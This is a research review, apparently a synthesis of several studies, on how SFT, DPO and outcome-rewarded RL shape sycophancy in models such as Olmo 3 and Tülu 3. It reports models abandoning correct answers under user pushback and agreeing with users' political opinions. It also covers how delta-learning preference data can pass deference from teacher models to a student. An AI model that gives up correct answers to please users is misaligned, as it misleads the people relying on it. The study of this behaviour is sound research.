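The final checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 come after RLVR. SmolLM3's final checkpoint merges its preference-tuned model with a checkpoint trained on long texts, so the last column for SmolLM3 doesn't show the effect of outcome rewards.

### What changed at the RL stage

RLVR changed the rates by less than 5 points, in no consistent direction. Across the three kinds of test, the changes were +4.1, +1.4 and −2.2 points in Olmo 3, and +0.6, −1.7 and +4.5 in Tülu 3. By comparison, changes at the DPO stage ranged from −10.2 to +19.1 points. After RLVR, Olmo 3 still gave up a third of its answers to easy questions when the user challenged them without naming another option, and nearly all its answers when the user named one.

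Mathematics is the better place to look for a benefit, because RLVR trained both models on it and a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a medical fact. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports the two subjects separately:

| | Capitulation after DPO | Capitulation after RLVR | Correction after DPO | Correction after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3, mathematics** | 53.5% | 60.6% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
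| **Olmo 3, medicine** | 82.2% | 81.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| **Tülu 3, mathematics** | 23.0% | 24.6% | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| **Tülu 3, medicine** | 69.9% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |

The whole increase in Olmo 3 comes from mathematics, where its rate of abandoning right answers rose by 7.1 points after RLVR. The reported margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 points. Tülu 3's capitulation rate in mathematics barely changed, but its correction rate fell by 11.2 points. Neither result is what one would expect if RLVR had taught the models to recheck their work when challenged.

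Part of this could come from a change in which questions the model answers correctly. A model that solves more problems after RLVR has new right answers to defend, and its remaining wrong answers are harder to correct. For this to explain all of Olmo 3's increase, at least 15% of its right answers would have to be new, even if it dropped every new one (7.1 / 46.5 = 0.15), which seems unlikely on grade-school problems. RLVR may also have made the replies longer, so that more of them hit the 756-token limit before reaching an answer and the judge marked some as wrong. The rates combine fake citations with plain assertions, so they don't show which kind of challenge became more effective.

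The largest change at Olmo 3's RL stage was in how often it agreed with users' opinions. The same study gave the models short biographies of users with stated views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked for the models' own position. Olmo 3 sided with the user in 71.6% of scored replies as a base model, 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after RLVR. On political questions, the rate rose from 75.2% to 93.0% during RLVR. The judge discarded replies without a clear stance, but the number of scored replies hardly varied between checkpoints, so a change in how often the model took sides doesn't explain the rise.

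At the same stage (RLVR), Tülu 3 rose by only 1.5 points, from 92.0% to the same 93.5%. Its RL stage had no judge for general chat, so Olmo 3's judge may explain why Olmo 3 rose more. But Tülu 3 had little room to rise, so the comparison can't show whether the judge was responsible. On a third benchmark, which scores advice for excessive validation and similar faults, Olmo 3 went from 87.9% to 86.8%, so its increase was not part of a general drift towards pleasing users.

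### Whether the same answers stay vulnerable

A model's average could stay stable even if RLVR made it much firmer on some questions and much weaker on others. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. Their questions are moral judgments. In one, the narrator swaps the chocolate chips in a friend's cookies for peanuts because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable"), had the user object, and measured the probability of each verdict in the model's next answer. They ran every item with both first verdicts, and subtracted the rate of switching after a neutral remark from the rate after an objection.

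This gives each checkpoint a pattern of how much pressure moves it on each of 240 items. To see how much of a finished model's pattern was already present at an earlier stage, Huang and Cai computed:

share predicted = 1 − (error using neutral responses and the earlier pattern) / (error using neutral responses alone)

The result is 1 if the earlier pattern predicts the final one perfectly and 0 if it adds nothing. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the DPO checkpoint scored 0.85, while another model trained from the same base by a different method scored 0.19. The DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions scored 0.91 and 0.92. RLVR therefore mostly didn't change which items were vulnerable. The prediction is a linear fit, so it would miss a uniform rise or fall in how much the model gives way, but the other studies measure that directly.

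The results are similar for Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models that Ettinger and colleagues trained by RL directly from the base model. The base model's pattern predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the patterns of five RL-Zero models, compared with at most 0.15 for the finished models in the main comparison, which went through SFT and DPO. This is some of the better evidence that outcome-rewarded RL by itself changes pushback behaviour less than the other stages do. However, it covers only moral verdicts, which involve no calculation to redo and were not rewarded in training.

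### Why the effect of preference tuning varies

All three studies found that DPO lowered capitulation in Tülu 3. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reported a drop of 5.8 points. Blank and colleagues found drops of 4.4 points under bare challenges and 10.2 points under challenges that named an alternative. Yao and colleagues found that the SFT checkpoint capitulated more than any other Tülu 3 checkpoint in every band of firmness. Because the tests were so different, their agreement is good evidence that preference tuning need not make a model deferential.

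In OLMo-2 the rate rose during DPO instead. It also rose during DPO in Olmo 3, but two studies measured increases of different sizes. Blank and colleagues report a rise from 12.5% to 31.6%, which would make DPO the main source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% and concludes that SFT and pre-training matter more. Both studies used the same checkpoints, so the difference must come from their tests.

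The most important factor is whether the user names another answer, as every rebuttal in SycEval does. When Blank and colleagues named a wrong option, Olmo 3 switched 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so their test shows no increase under that kind of pressure either. The rate after SFT was already so close to 100% that DPO could hardly have raised it. The doubling appears only in the bare challenges, which the SFT checkpoint usually withstood. Averaged over all 17 challenges, the rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

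Even among bare challenges, the effect of DPO varies widely with the wording. One of the 11 wordings overturned no answers at any of the three stages. Another overturned 65.4% of answers after SFT and 92.1% after DPO, and a third overturned 10.3% after SFT and 59.5% after DPO. A researcher who tested only one wording could have reported no effect of DPO or a nearly sixfold increase.

The effect of DPO in SycEval also varied by subject: it raised Olmo 3's capitulation rate by 6.6 points in mathematics and lowered it by 4.5 in medicine, for a pooled rise of 3.3 points. SycEval challenged each checkpoint only on questions it had answered correctly, so a shared set of questions would have made the comparison cleaner.

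These differences undercut the main summary statistic in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Its SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned models on every benchmark, which suggests that preference tuning added little. But under the bare challenges, the rate for Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint was only 40% of the rate for its DPO checkpoint. The study's conclusion holds better for opinions and social flattery, where most of the increase in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 came before preference tuning.

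Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 went in opposite directions after DPO, which the method itself doesn't explain. Their preference data differ, and Blank and colleagues trace Olmo 3's increase to the pair of models that wrote the better and worse replies in its data.

### Whether base models give way

Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, dropped 59.0% of its right answers in SycEval but far fewer in the test by Yao and colleagues. When the user in that test said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the model dropped 20% or less at every level of firmness, and almost none of the answers it held most firmly. Yao and colleagues conclude that capitulation in conversation comes largely from post-training.

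A base model continues a document, so its response depends heavily on the document's layout. In SycEval, the transcript for base models ended with the label "Revised Answer:". Text after that label will usually give a different answer, whatever the model would otherwise do. Half of the rebuttals also came before the question, and Yao and colleagues found that base models do follow a user's claim placed there. When the same researchers had the user name a wrong option in conversation, Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time, regardless of how firm its answer was. Together these differences could account for most of the gap.

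SycEval also has no control for answers that would have changed anyway. This matters most for base models. Huang and Cai gave a verdict to the checkpoint from the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pre-training stage, then added the neutral remark "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". The model abandoned the verdict 46% of the time.

After subtracting the neutral rate, Huang and Cai still found that most base models yield. In the finished Olmo 3 base model, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching by 54 percentage points. Most of this effect appeared within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late phase of pre-training, when it rose from 24 to 59 points just as data containing instructions entered the mix. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect was 10 points in the base model and rose to 27 at SFT. Both models may have picked up the behaviour from examples of following instructions,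 which developers now introduce at different points. If so, there is no general answer to whether "base models" capitulate, because the label covers models that have seen very different data.

The number of possible answers also contributes to the disagreement. Huang and Cai's questions have only two verdicts, so even a bare challenge reveals which one the user prefers. With four options, "I don't think that's right" leaves three candidates. Yao and colleagues saw the same thing in their own data, where base models were steady except on a dataset of two-option questions.

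One apparent conflict probably comes from a misreading. Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as finding that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time. The paper reports capitulation rates of 40.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 51.7% for Llama 3.2 3B on questions about common misconceptions. But its experiment altered the models' internal activations to reduce capitulation, and "base" appears to mean the model without that alteration. The sample reply ("You are absolutely correct to question me!") is also typical of a chat model. The figures are best read as further evidence that small chat models readily give way to a bare challenge.

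A disagreement about claims in the first prompt is harder to resolve. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models generally change their answers much less than tuned ones in response to a casual hint, a wrongly labelled example or a fake earlier reply. In Yao and colleagues' data, however, base models changed their answers more often than the firmer tuned models when the claim was in the prompt. The two studies therefore disagree about changed answers themselves, although Yao and colleagues suggest that the conflict disappears once changed answers are separated from the push behind them. The different cues may be part of the reason, since a fake earlier reply is closer to a conversation than to a claim in a prompt.

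### Firmness and push across the stages

Yao and colleagues measured the gap in log-probability between each model's first and second choices before anyone challenged its answer. Post-training made the median gap 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the model family and dataset. Model size had much less effect. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had a median gap of 3.5, which makes the first choice about 33 times as likely as the second. The tuned 8-billion-parameter version had a median gap of 5.0, which makes it about 148 times as likely.

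Accuracy did not grow to match. The typical released model gave its answers a probability of at least 0.89 on every dataset, but the models answered 57 to 71% of the MMLU questions correctly. In Tülu 3, the lead grew through SFT and DPO and then stayed the same through RLVR, while MMLU accuracy was 63% after SFT, 63% after DPO and 64% after RLVR. These results don't support the idea that RLVR makes a model firmer by making it more accurate. However, MMLU is a general exam, so a gain confined to mathematics would barely show up in it.

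When the user's claim came in the first prompt, the tuned models' extra firmness protected their answers. "I think the answer is B" moved a model by roughly similar amounts whether its lead was small or large. The shifts varied by a factor of two or three at most, while the leads varied several-fold. Llama 3.1, for example, moved by 2 to 4 at both sizes, and a shift of 4 overturns a lead of 3.5 but not one of 5.0. Tuned models therefore changed fewer answers than their base models, though they gave the user's claim no less weight. De Marez and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models in six families and similarly concluded that tuning mainly made models firmer, rather than reducing how far the claim moved them. Their main comparison treats instruction tuning as a single step, so it can't show whether SFT, DPO or RL caused the effect.

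Base models also already distinguished between sources. A professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and a user's insistence moved them more than a tentative guess. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind for each pair of base and released models on each dataset, and the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training changed the size of the differences in only some families. OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral came to give the professor and the user considerably more weight than a sentence that only mentioned the option. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 showed roughly the same differences as their shared base model.

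In conversation, firmness protected the answers far less. A bare challenge made most released models drop more than half of their most loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Firmness most clearly failed to help in OLMo-2, whose lead grew at every stage, including the last, as did the share of right answers it abandoned. The effect of the challenge must therefore have grown faster than the firmness of the answers.

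Naming an alternative often made models abandon even their firmest answers. On the fifth of questions where each model's lead was largest, OLMo-2 switched every time at all three post-trained stages, and the released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models switched nearly every time. Tülu 3 switched on between a third and three quarters of these questions, depending on the stage. Qwen2.5 abandoned nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. It was the only released model that kept its firmest answers more often than its base model did. Consistent with this pattern, Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 switched on at least 94% of questions that were easy enough for every model in the study.

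Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model responds the same way however sure it was, because the model then isn't weighing the user's claim as evidence. The term fits OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral under a named alternative. Under a bare challenge, however, every tuned model kept its firm answers more often than its loose ones, and Qwen2.5 also did so under a named alternative. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that models give up answers at a rate unrelated to firmness is therefore too broad.

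### Models that had room to reason

Yao and colleagues read the answer from a single letter, and Blank and colleagues allowed ten tokens. Neither test lets a model rework the problem, which is what RLVR should teach it to do, on the optimistic view. This restriction could bias the results in either direction. A model that would have rechecked its work and kept its answer may switch when it must answer at once. But a model allowed to write freely can also reason itself out of a right answer, as OLMo-2 7B did in Lee's experiment.

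SycEval allowed several hundred tokens, but the researchers used the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which doesn't produce a long reasoning trace, and switched off SmolLM3's thinking mode. Results from an intermediate checkpoint of SmolLM3 hint that reasoning might help a model keep its right answers. This checkpoint had just finished mid-training on reasoning text, and in another of the study's tests it wrote out its reasoning as ordinary text before answering. In mathematics it dropped 8.2% of its right answers, the lowest rate of any checkpoint in the study, and corrected 49.8% of its wrong ones. After SFT, with thinking off, the model dropped 37.0% and corrected 47.9%.

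The reasoning checkpoint kept far more right answers without becoming worse at accepting corrections. It had never been trained with outcome rewards, so if the reasoning was responsible, learning from examples of reasoning was enough for the effect. But the two checkpoints also differ in their training. Replies that ran out of tokens may also have lowered the measured capitulation rate, because SycEval doesn't count a reply without a usable answer as a capitulation. In medicine, where the questions needed less working out, the reasoning checkpoint still dropped 69.6% of its right answers.

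Olmo 3 Think would be the natural model for a full test, but no published study appears to have run a two-turn test on the checkpoint from each training stage with reasoning on. Tang and colleagues compared only the finished Think and Instruct models. Huang and Cai followed Think through its stages and found that post-training as a whole raised its capitulation on moral questions and lowered Instruct's, in both cases by about 15 points or less. Their main measure is the probability of one word at a fixed place in the reply, so it doesn't show what Think would decide after reasoning about the objection. The comparison also doesn't show which stage was responsible.

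Shared training complicates any comparison between Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already been trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, and Instruct's SFT added about 2.2 million examples with the traces removed. The fall in Olmo 3's capitulation rate in SycEval, from 78.4% for the base model to 60.5% after SFT, therefore covers both rounds of training.

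To study how varied the outputs are, the same paper tested all three Think checkpoints both as usual and with an empty reasoning block inserted so that the model had to answer straight away. The method would work equally well for studying pushback. Running both modes before and after RLVR would show whether any fall in Think's capitulation rate depends on the model reworking the problem or persists when it must answer at once.

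## Retraining the preference stage while the rest stays fixed

DPO made Olmo 3 far more likely to give up a correct answer under a bare challenge, and Tülu 3 less likely. But the two DPO stages used different prompts, replies and ways of choosing the better reply, and started from different models. We can't tell from the released checkpoints which of these differences mattered.

Retraining the preference stage can test how one ingredient of its data affects the model. A researcher starts again from the SFT checkpoint and changes only that ingredient, keeping the prompts and training settings the same. If two models trained this way behave differently, the cause is either that ingredient or chance variation between runs. Blank and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They changed which models wrote the replies (the teachers) and measured how often the newly trained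 model (the student) capitulated. In one comparison, they kept the same replies and swapped which one in each pair was labeled as preferred.

### Learning from a difference

About half of Olmo 3's preference data comes from a method called delta learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a cheaper alternative to having a strong model judge every pair. A larger model writes every preferred reply and a smaller one from the same family writes every rejected reply, and nobody checks which is better. Neither model has to be stronger than the one being trained, because that model learns from the difference between their replies.

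In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO taught a model the direction of the difference between two replies and pushed it far beyond both. They started with a small Llama model that used 5.9 bold headings per reply on average. SFT on replies with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as the model imitated the examples. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and when both replies had three headings, it barely changed.

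The recipe also works for ordinary training. Geng and colleagues retrained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on replies from Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and matched the official model's average on 11 benchmarks. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the result to reasoning. DPO on pairs from a weaker model helped about as much as on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, although SFT on the weaker model's preferred replies made the student worse.

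Olmo 3's preference data has three parts. The delta-learning part has 125,000 pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred replies and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between replies from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues trained one student on each of the two large parts. Under bare challenges, the student trained on GPT-judged pairs dropped 21.1% of its correct answers, and the student trained on delta-learning pairs dropped 38.1%. The SFT checkpoint dropped 12.5%, and the official DPO checkpoint dropped 31.6%.

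### Swapping the teachers

Blank and colleagues then regenerated the replies to the delta-learning prompts with nine teachers from three families and trained 15 more students. The table shows a selection, with each teacher's own capitulation rate in brackets. All rates are for bare challenges.

| Preferred teacher | Rejected teacher | Student's capitulation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
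| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

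The comparison between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B is the cleanest. The student capitulated 12.5% of the time before training, 38.1% after training with the original labels (the paper's main text gives 35%), and 0.6% after training with the labels reversed. The prompts and replies were identical in both cases, so the direction of the preference caused the difference.

However, reversing the labels does not solve the problem. The student trained on reversed labels still switched its answer 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong option. It also learned the small model's habits, and its accuracy on the full MMLU exam fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Much of that drop came from wordy replies that hit the length limit before naming an option.

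### Why the ratio of the teachers' rates should matter

The preferred teacher's own rate is a poor guide to the student's. OLMo-2 7B capitulated 46.4% of the time and produced a student at 17.9%, while Qwen3-14B capitulated 5.3% of the time and, paired with the smallest Qwen, produced one at 36.5%. Blank and colleagues explain this from the DPO objective, which gives each reply *y* an implicit reward:

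reward(*y*) = β × log [p(*y*) after training / p(*y*) before training]

DPO adjusts the student until the difference between two replies' rewards matches the log-odds that the first is the preferred one. Suppose teacher *C* wrote every preferred reply and teacher *R* every rejected one. Guessing which reply is preferred then amounts to guessing who wrote it, and the rewards that do this best are, up to a constant:

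reward(*y*) = log [p_C(*y*) / p_R(*y*)]

The student therefore gains reward for whatever *C* does more often than *R*, in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio. If this applied directly to challenged answers, the rates of the original Qwen pair would give a reward of ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1 for giving way and ln(86.4/99.4) = −0.14 for standing firm. Training would favour giving way even though the preferred teacher stands firm six times out of seven, because the rejected teacher almost never gives way. This also explains how a student can end up more deferential than both of its teachers, as with the bold headings.

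The log-ratio of the teachers' rates predicted the students' rates (R² = 0.76). But the derivation covers only replies to the training prompts, and almost none of those prompts contain a challenge, so it doesn't explain why a difference between the teachers' ordinary replies should carry over to conversations that do contain one.

The teachers' sizes could also explain the published rates, because preferred teachers are usually both larger and more deferential than rejected ones. Across the 16 teacher pairings with published rates, the log-ratio of the teachers' sizes predicts the students' rates about as well as the log-ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates does, with R² of roughly 0.82 and 0.77 respectively. Without the six pairings that include Qwen3-0.6B, R² falls to about 0.50 for size and 0.18 for capitulation, though ten pairings are too few for a firm comparison.

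Two sets of teachers separate size from deference, but their results conflict. Qwen3-14B capitulates slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring the 14B model nearly doubled the student's capitulation rate, and preferring the 4B model roughly halved it. This favours size as the explanation. In the OLMo-2 family, the smaller model capitulates more, and preferring it produced the more deferential student. This favours deference, the explanation that Blank and colleagues give. Students might also learn something else that comes with size, such as following instructions more readily. That could make them capitulate more, because several of the challenges are commands, such as "Correct yourself immediately". The choice of teachers clearly affects capitulation, but it's less certain which of their properties matters.

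### Tülu 3 and other training methods

The retraining also explains why DPO had opposite effects in the two released models. Blank and colleagues started from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which dropped 11.4% of its right answers under bare challenges. When they trained it on Tülu 3's own preference prompts with replies from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Training the same checkpoint on Olmo 3's full preference data raised the rate to 28.6%. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used replies from many models judged by GPT-4o, had lowered it to 7.0%. The contrast between the released models therefore comes from their different preference data, not from Tülu 3's base model or SFT.

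The increase is limited to bare challenges. When the user named a wrong option, the retrained Tülu students switched about 60% of the time, down from 71.4% after SFT. Tülu 3's rate had room to rise, unlike Olmo 3's, which was already near 100%. The drop partly fits the idea that students learn the difference between their teachers, since Qwen3-32B switches slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B in this condition (54.0% against 59.1%). But the Olmo 3 student trained on the reversed labels should then have switched slightly more often, and its rate fell too.

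Methods other than DPO also have this effect. Blank and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 with six other objectives that contrast good and bad replies (KTO, two forms of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), and the resulting models capitulated at rates between 32.4% and 44.5%. The highest figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second replies contained no readable answer, but ORPO reached 44.1% with almost no unreadable replies.

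SFT on the preferred replies alone raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. If the preferred replies simply demonstrated deference, imitating them should have had a larger effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the SFT run used five times DPO's learning rate, but the result is consistent with the heading experiment, where contrast changed the model much more than imitation did.

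### Looking for deference in the data

Blank and colleagues found little evidence that the preference data contain examples of a model giving in, which would be the simplest explanation. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn, and a keyword search followed by an automated check found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, the user typically asks the model to add something it missed, both replies comply, and the preferred one is simply better written.

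The preference pairs also show no broader bias towards agreement. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score how far each reply in all 260,000 pairs endorsed the user's position, without telling it which reply was preferred. When only one reply agreed with the user, it was the preferred reply in 10.6% of cases where the user was wrong and 87.3% of cases where the user was right. A person reading these pairs would conclude that they train a model to be accurate.

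Blank and colleagues then tried to filter out the training pairs responsible for capitulation. They recorded how the model's internal activations on challenged questions changed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their two replies matched that change, and removed the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce capitulation. Removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

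This suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the data, as does the effect of dataset size. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs capitulated 14.3% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. Because 75,000 random pairs were enough to match the official checkpoint, removing 60,000 of the 260,000 could have reduced capitulation only if the responsible pairs were concentrated among those removed. The filter might also have failed to recognise the responsible pairs.

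An independent study of the same data supports the same conclusion. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the replies and found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, more often in rejected replies than in preferred ones. They also built a better detector from the SFT model's activations. Using it to steer the model could move the rate of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the detector ranked highest reduced capitulation only slightly. The words that activated it in the training data looked no more related to sycophancy than those that activated a random detector.

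Fel and colleagues had more success when they kept the data unchanged and added a penalty to the DPO objective whenever the student's preference between two replies depended on the internal direction associated with giving way. Capitulation stayed close to its SFT level, and the student kept the benchmark gains from DPO. When they had removed data or lowered the learning rate, less capitulation had come with smaller gains. The gains therefore don't depend on deference, which is a side effect of this preference training.

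### How a fixed pair of teachers leaves a trace

Part of the explanation is that a fixed pair of teachers makes every difference between them informative. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a trait that appears in a share p_C of the preferred teacher's replies and a share p_R of the other's. They prove that someone who sees only this trait can pick out the preferred reply with accuracy:

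accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_C − p_R|

If the teacher whose replies are preferred uses bullet points in 70% of them and the other teacher in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred reply 70% of the time. More data from the same two teachers doesn't weaken this clue, but drawing replies from many teachers does, because the teacher that uses more bullet points is then sometimes the rejected one. Traits that are generally more common in better models still help identify the preferred reply even with many teachers, which may be why the GPT-judged pairs still raised capitulation to 21.1%.

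In practice the clues can be very strong. For two of the teacher pairs that Curci and colleagues tested on grade-school mathematics, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could distinguish preferred from rejected replies, well in one case and perfectly in the other. Developers can control a trait they know about. For instance, Ettinger and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model wrote longer replies, and limited the length difference to 100 tokens in Olmo 3's chat and multi-turn pairs. But they could not have balanced a tendency to give way under pressure by inspecting single-turn replies, because it never appears in them. Curci and colleagues' proof explains how a teacher's habits in general can reach a student, but they did not test sycophancy, so it does not show which habits lead a model to give way.

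Preference data can therefore teach a model to defer even when nobody prefers agreement. This differs from deference caused by raters who like being agreed with. Checking the data for flattery would not reveal the problem, but testing the teachers for capitulation before using them might. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing preferred and rejected teachers that capitulate at similar rates, most practically by having a judge select from a large pool.

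### A teacher trained by reasoning RL

Qwen3-32B, the more deferential teacher under bare challenges, had been through RL on problems with checkable answers, while Qwen3-0.6B had not. We can't conclude from this comparison that outcome rewards made Qwen3-32B deferential and that preference tuning passed that deference on to Olmo 3, because the two teachers differ in other ways. Qwen3-32B is more than 50 times as large, and its training also included general RL with a reward model fitted to human preferences.

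The small model could also have absorbed the effects of RL indirectly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the last stage of its training matched its output probabilities to those of Qwen3-32B or a larger model, which had itself been trained with RL.

Another problem is that the models replied without long reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues switched it off for the Qwen replies in their multi-turn data, and the ten-token limit in Blank and colleagues' test left the teachers no room for it. These rates therefore describe how a model trained by reasoning RL behaves when it can't reason. The ranking also depends on the challenge, since Qwen3-32B was the firmer of the two when the user named an alternative.

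### The experiment that is still missing

The teacher-swap results come from students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on easy factual multiple-choice questions with one-letter replies. Fel and colleagues extended the DPO finding to students with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the increase was smaller at 32 billion. Blank and colleagues' margins of error account for the number of test answers, but not for how much a student's rate would vary across repeats of the same training run.

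The larger gap for outcome-rewarded RL is that Blank and colleagues stopped their retraining at the preference stage. Their evidence about RL comes only from the released checkpoints, where the capitulation rate under bare challenges barely changed after RLVR. A direct test would keep the preference stage fixed and vary the RL. Two of the existing students would make good starting points, because their MMLU accuracy is almost the same (57.7% and 57.6%) but their capitulation rates differ widely (38.1% and 11.9%). The first was trained to prefer responses from Qwen3-32B over those from Qwen3-0.6B, and the second to prefer responses from OLMo-2 32B over those from OLMo-2 7B.

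Researchers could train three copies of each student with RL on the same problems for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. The first copy would be rewarded for correct answers and the second at random. The third would be rewarded for correct answers and also trained on general chat scored by a judge, as Olmo 3 was. If rewarding correct answers teaches resistance, the first copies should capitulate less than the randomly rewarded ones, with the clearest drop in the more deferential student. If it has no effect on how models respond to pushback, the gap between the two students should remain. If it encourages deference, the first copies should capitulate more than the randomly rewarded ones, and comparing the third copies with the first would show how much the chat judge adds. Testing every copy with both short and long replies would show whether any gain in resistance depends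 on having room to recheck the answer.

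## Whether a model that keeps its answer trusts its derivation or is only harder to move

A model can keep a right answer under pushback because it rechecked its working, or because it repeats whatever it said before. The correction rate can distinguish these cases, unlike the capitulation rate, because only a model that rechecks its working will also find some of its own mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, and each drops 7 of those answers when a user asks "Are you sure?" Both have a capitulation rate of 10%. But if one also corrects 15 of its 30 wrong answers and the other corrects only one, they end with 78 and 64 right, respectively. Outcome-rewarded RL could produce either model, and there is reason to check which, because Yao and colleagues found that post-training raises firmness far more than accuracy.

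Lee added a fixed vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, which had to answer without reasoning, and produced an extreme case of a model that is only harder to move. The capitulation rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not improve.

A low correction rate can make a model look more stubborn than it is, depending on how the rate is calculated. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on questions about computer-generated images and had a user assert a different answer. It then subtracted the rate at which each model changed its answer when simply asked again. After the subtraction, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest capitulation rate of the ten (6.2 points) and also the lowest correction rate (15.4 points), while Grok 4.6 had a similarly low capitulation rate but a higher correction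 rate. Before the subtraction, Gemini corrected more of its wrong answers than Grok on four of the five types of question, including 49.6% against 37.2% on questions about measurement. Gemini must have corrected many mistakes without being told the answer, and the subtraction removes those corrections.

### Repeating the same wrong answer

The most direct evidence that outcome-rewarded RL makes models repeat themselves comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with one attempt at each. They then gave it up to five attempts per problem and told it to try again after each wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it never solved. In one example, it wrongly assumed that the letters of a word lined up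 with the start of a repeating pattern, then gave the same derivation in all four later turns. Before RL, the model had tried several approaches to that problem but also failed.

Liu and colleagues also compared published models from before and after RL. They measured the share of answers that a model had not already given in an earlier turn, and it fell under all four RL algorithms they examined. (DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.)

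| Algorithm | Model size | New answers before RL | New answers after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DAPO** | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| **Dr. GRPO** | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| **GRPO** | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| **PPO** | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

In these four pairs, developers applied RL directly to a base model, so SFT and preference tuning can't explain the drop. But a base model may vary its answers for poor reasons, such as losing track of the question, so some of the lost variety may have been worthless.

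### Why sharper probabilities produce repetition

Liu and colleagues explain the repetition by the way RL concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. The chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers:

chance of a match = Σ p(*y*)²

Suppose a model asked to add the numbers from 1 to 20 answers 200 half the time and 210 the other half. Two attempts match half the time (0.25 + 0.25), and five attempts all give 200 about 3% of the time. If training raises the probability of 200 to 0.9, two attempts match 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01), and five attempts all give 200 about 59% of the time.

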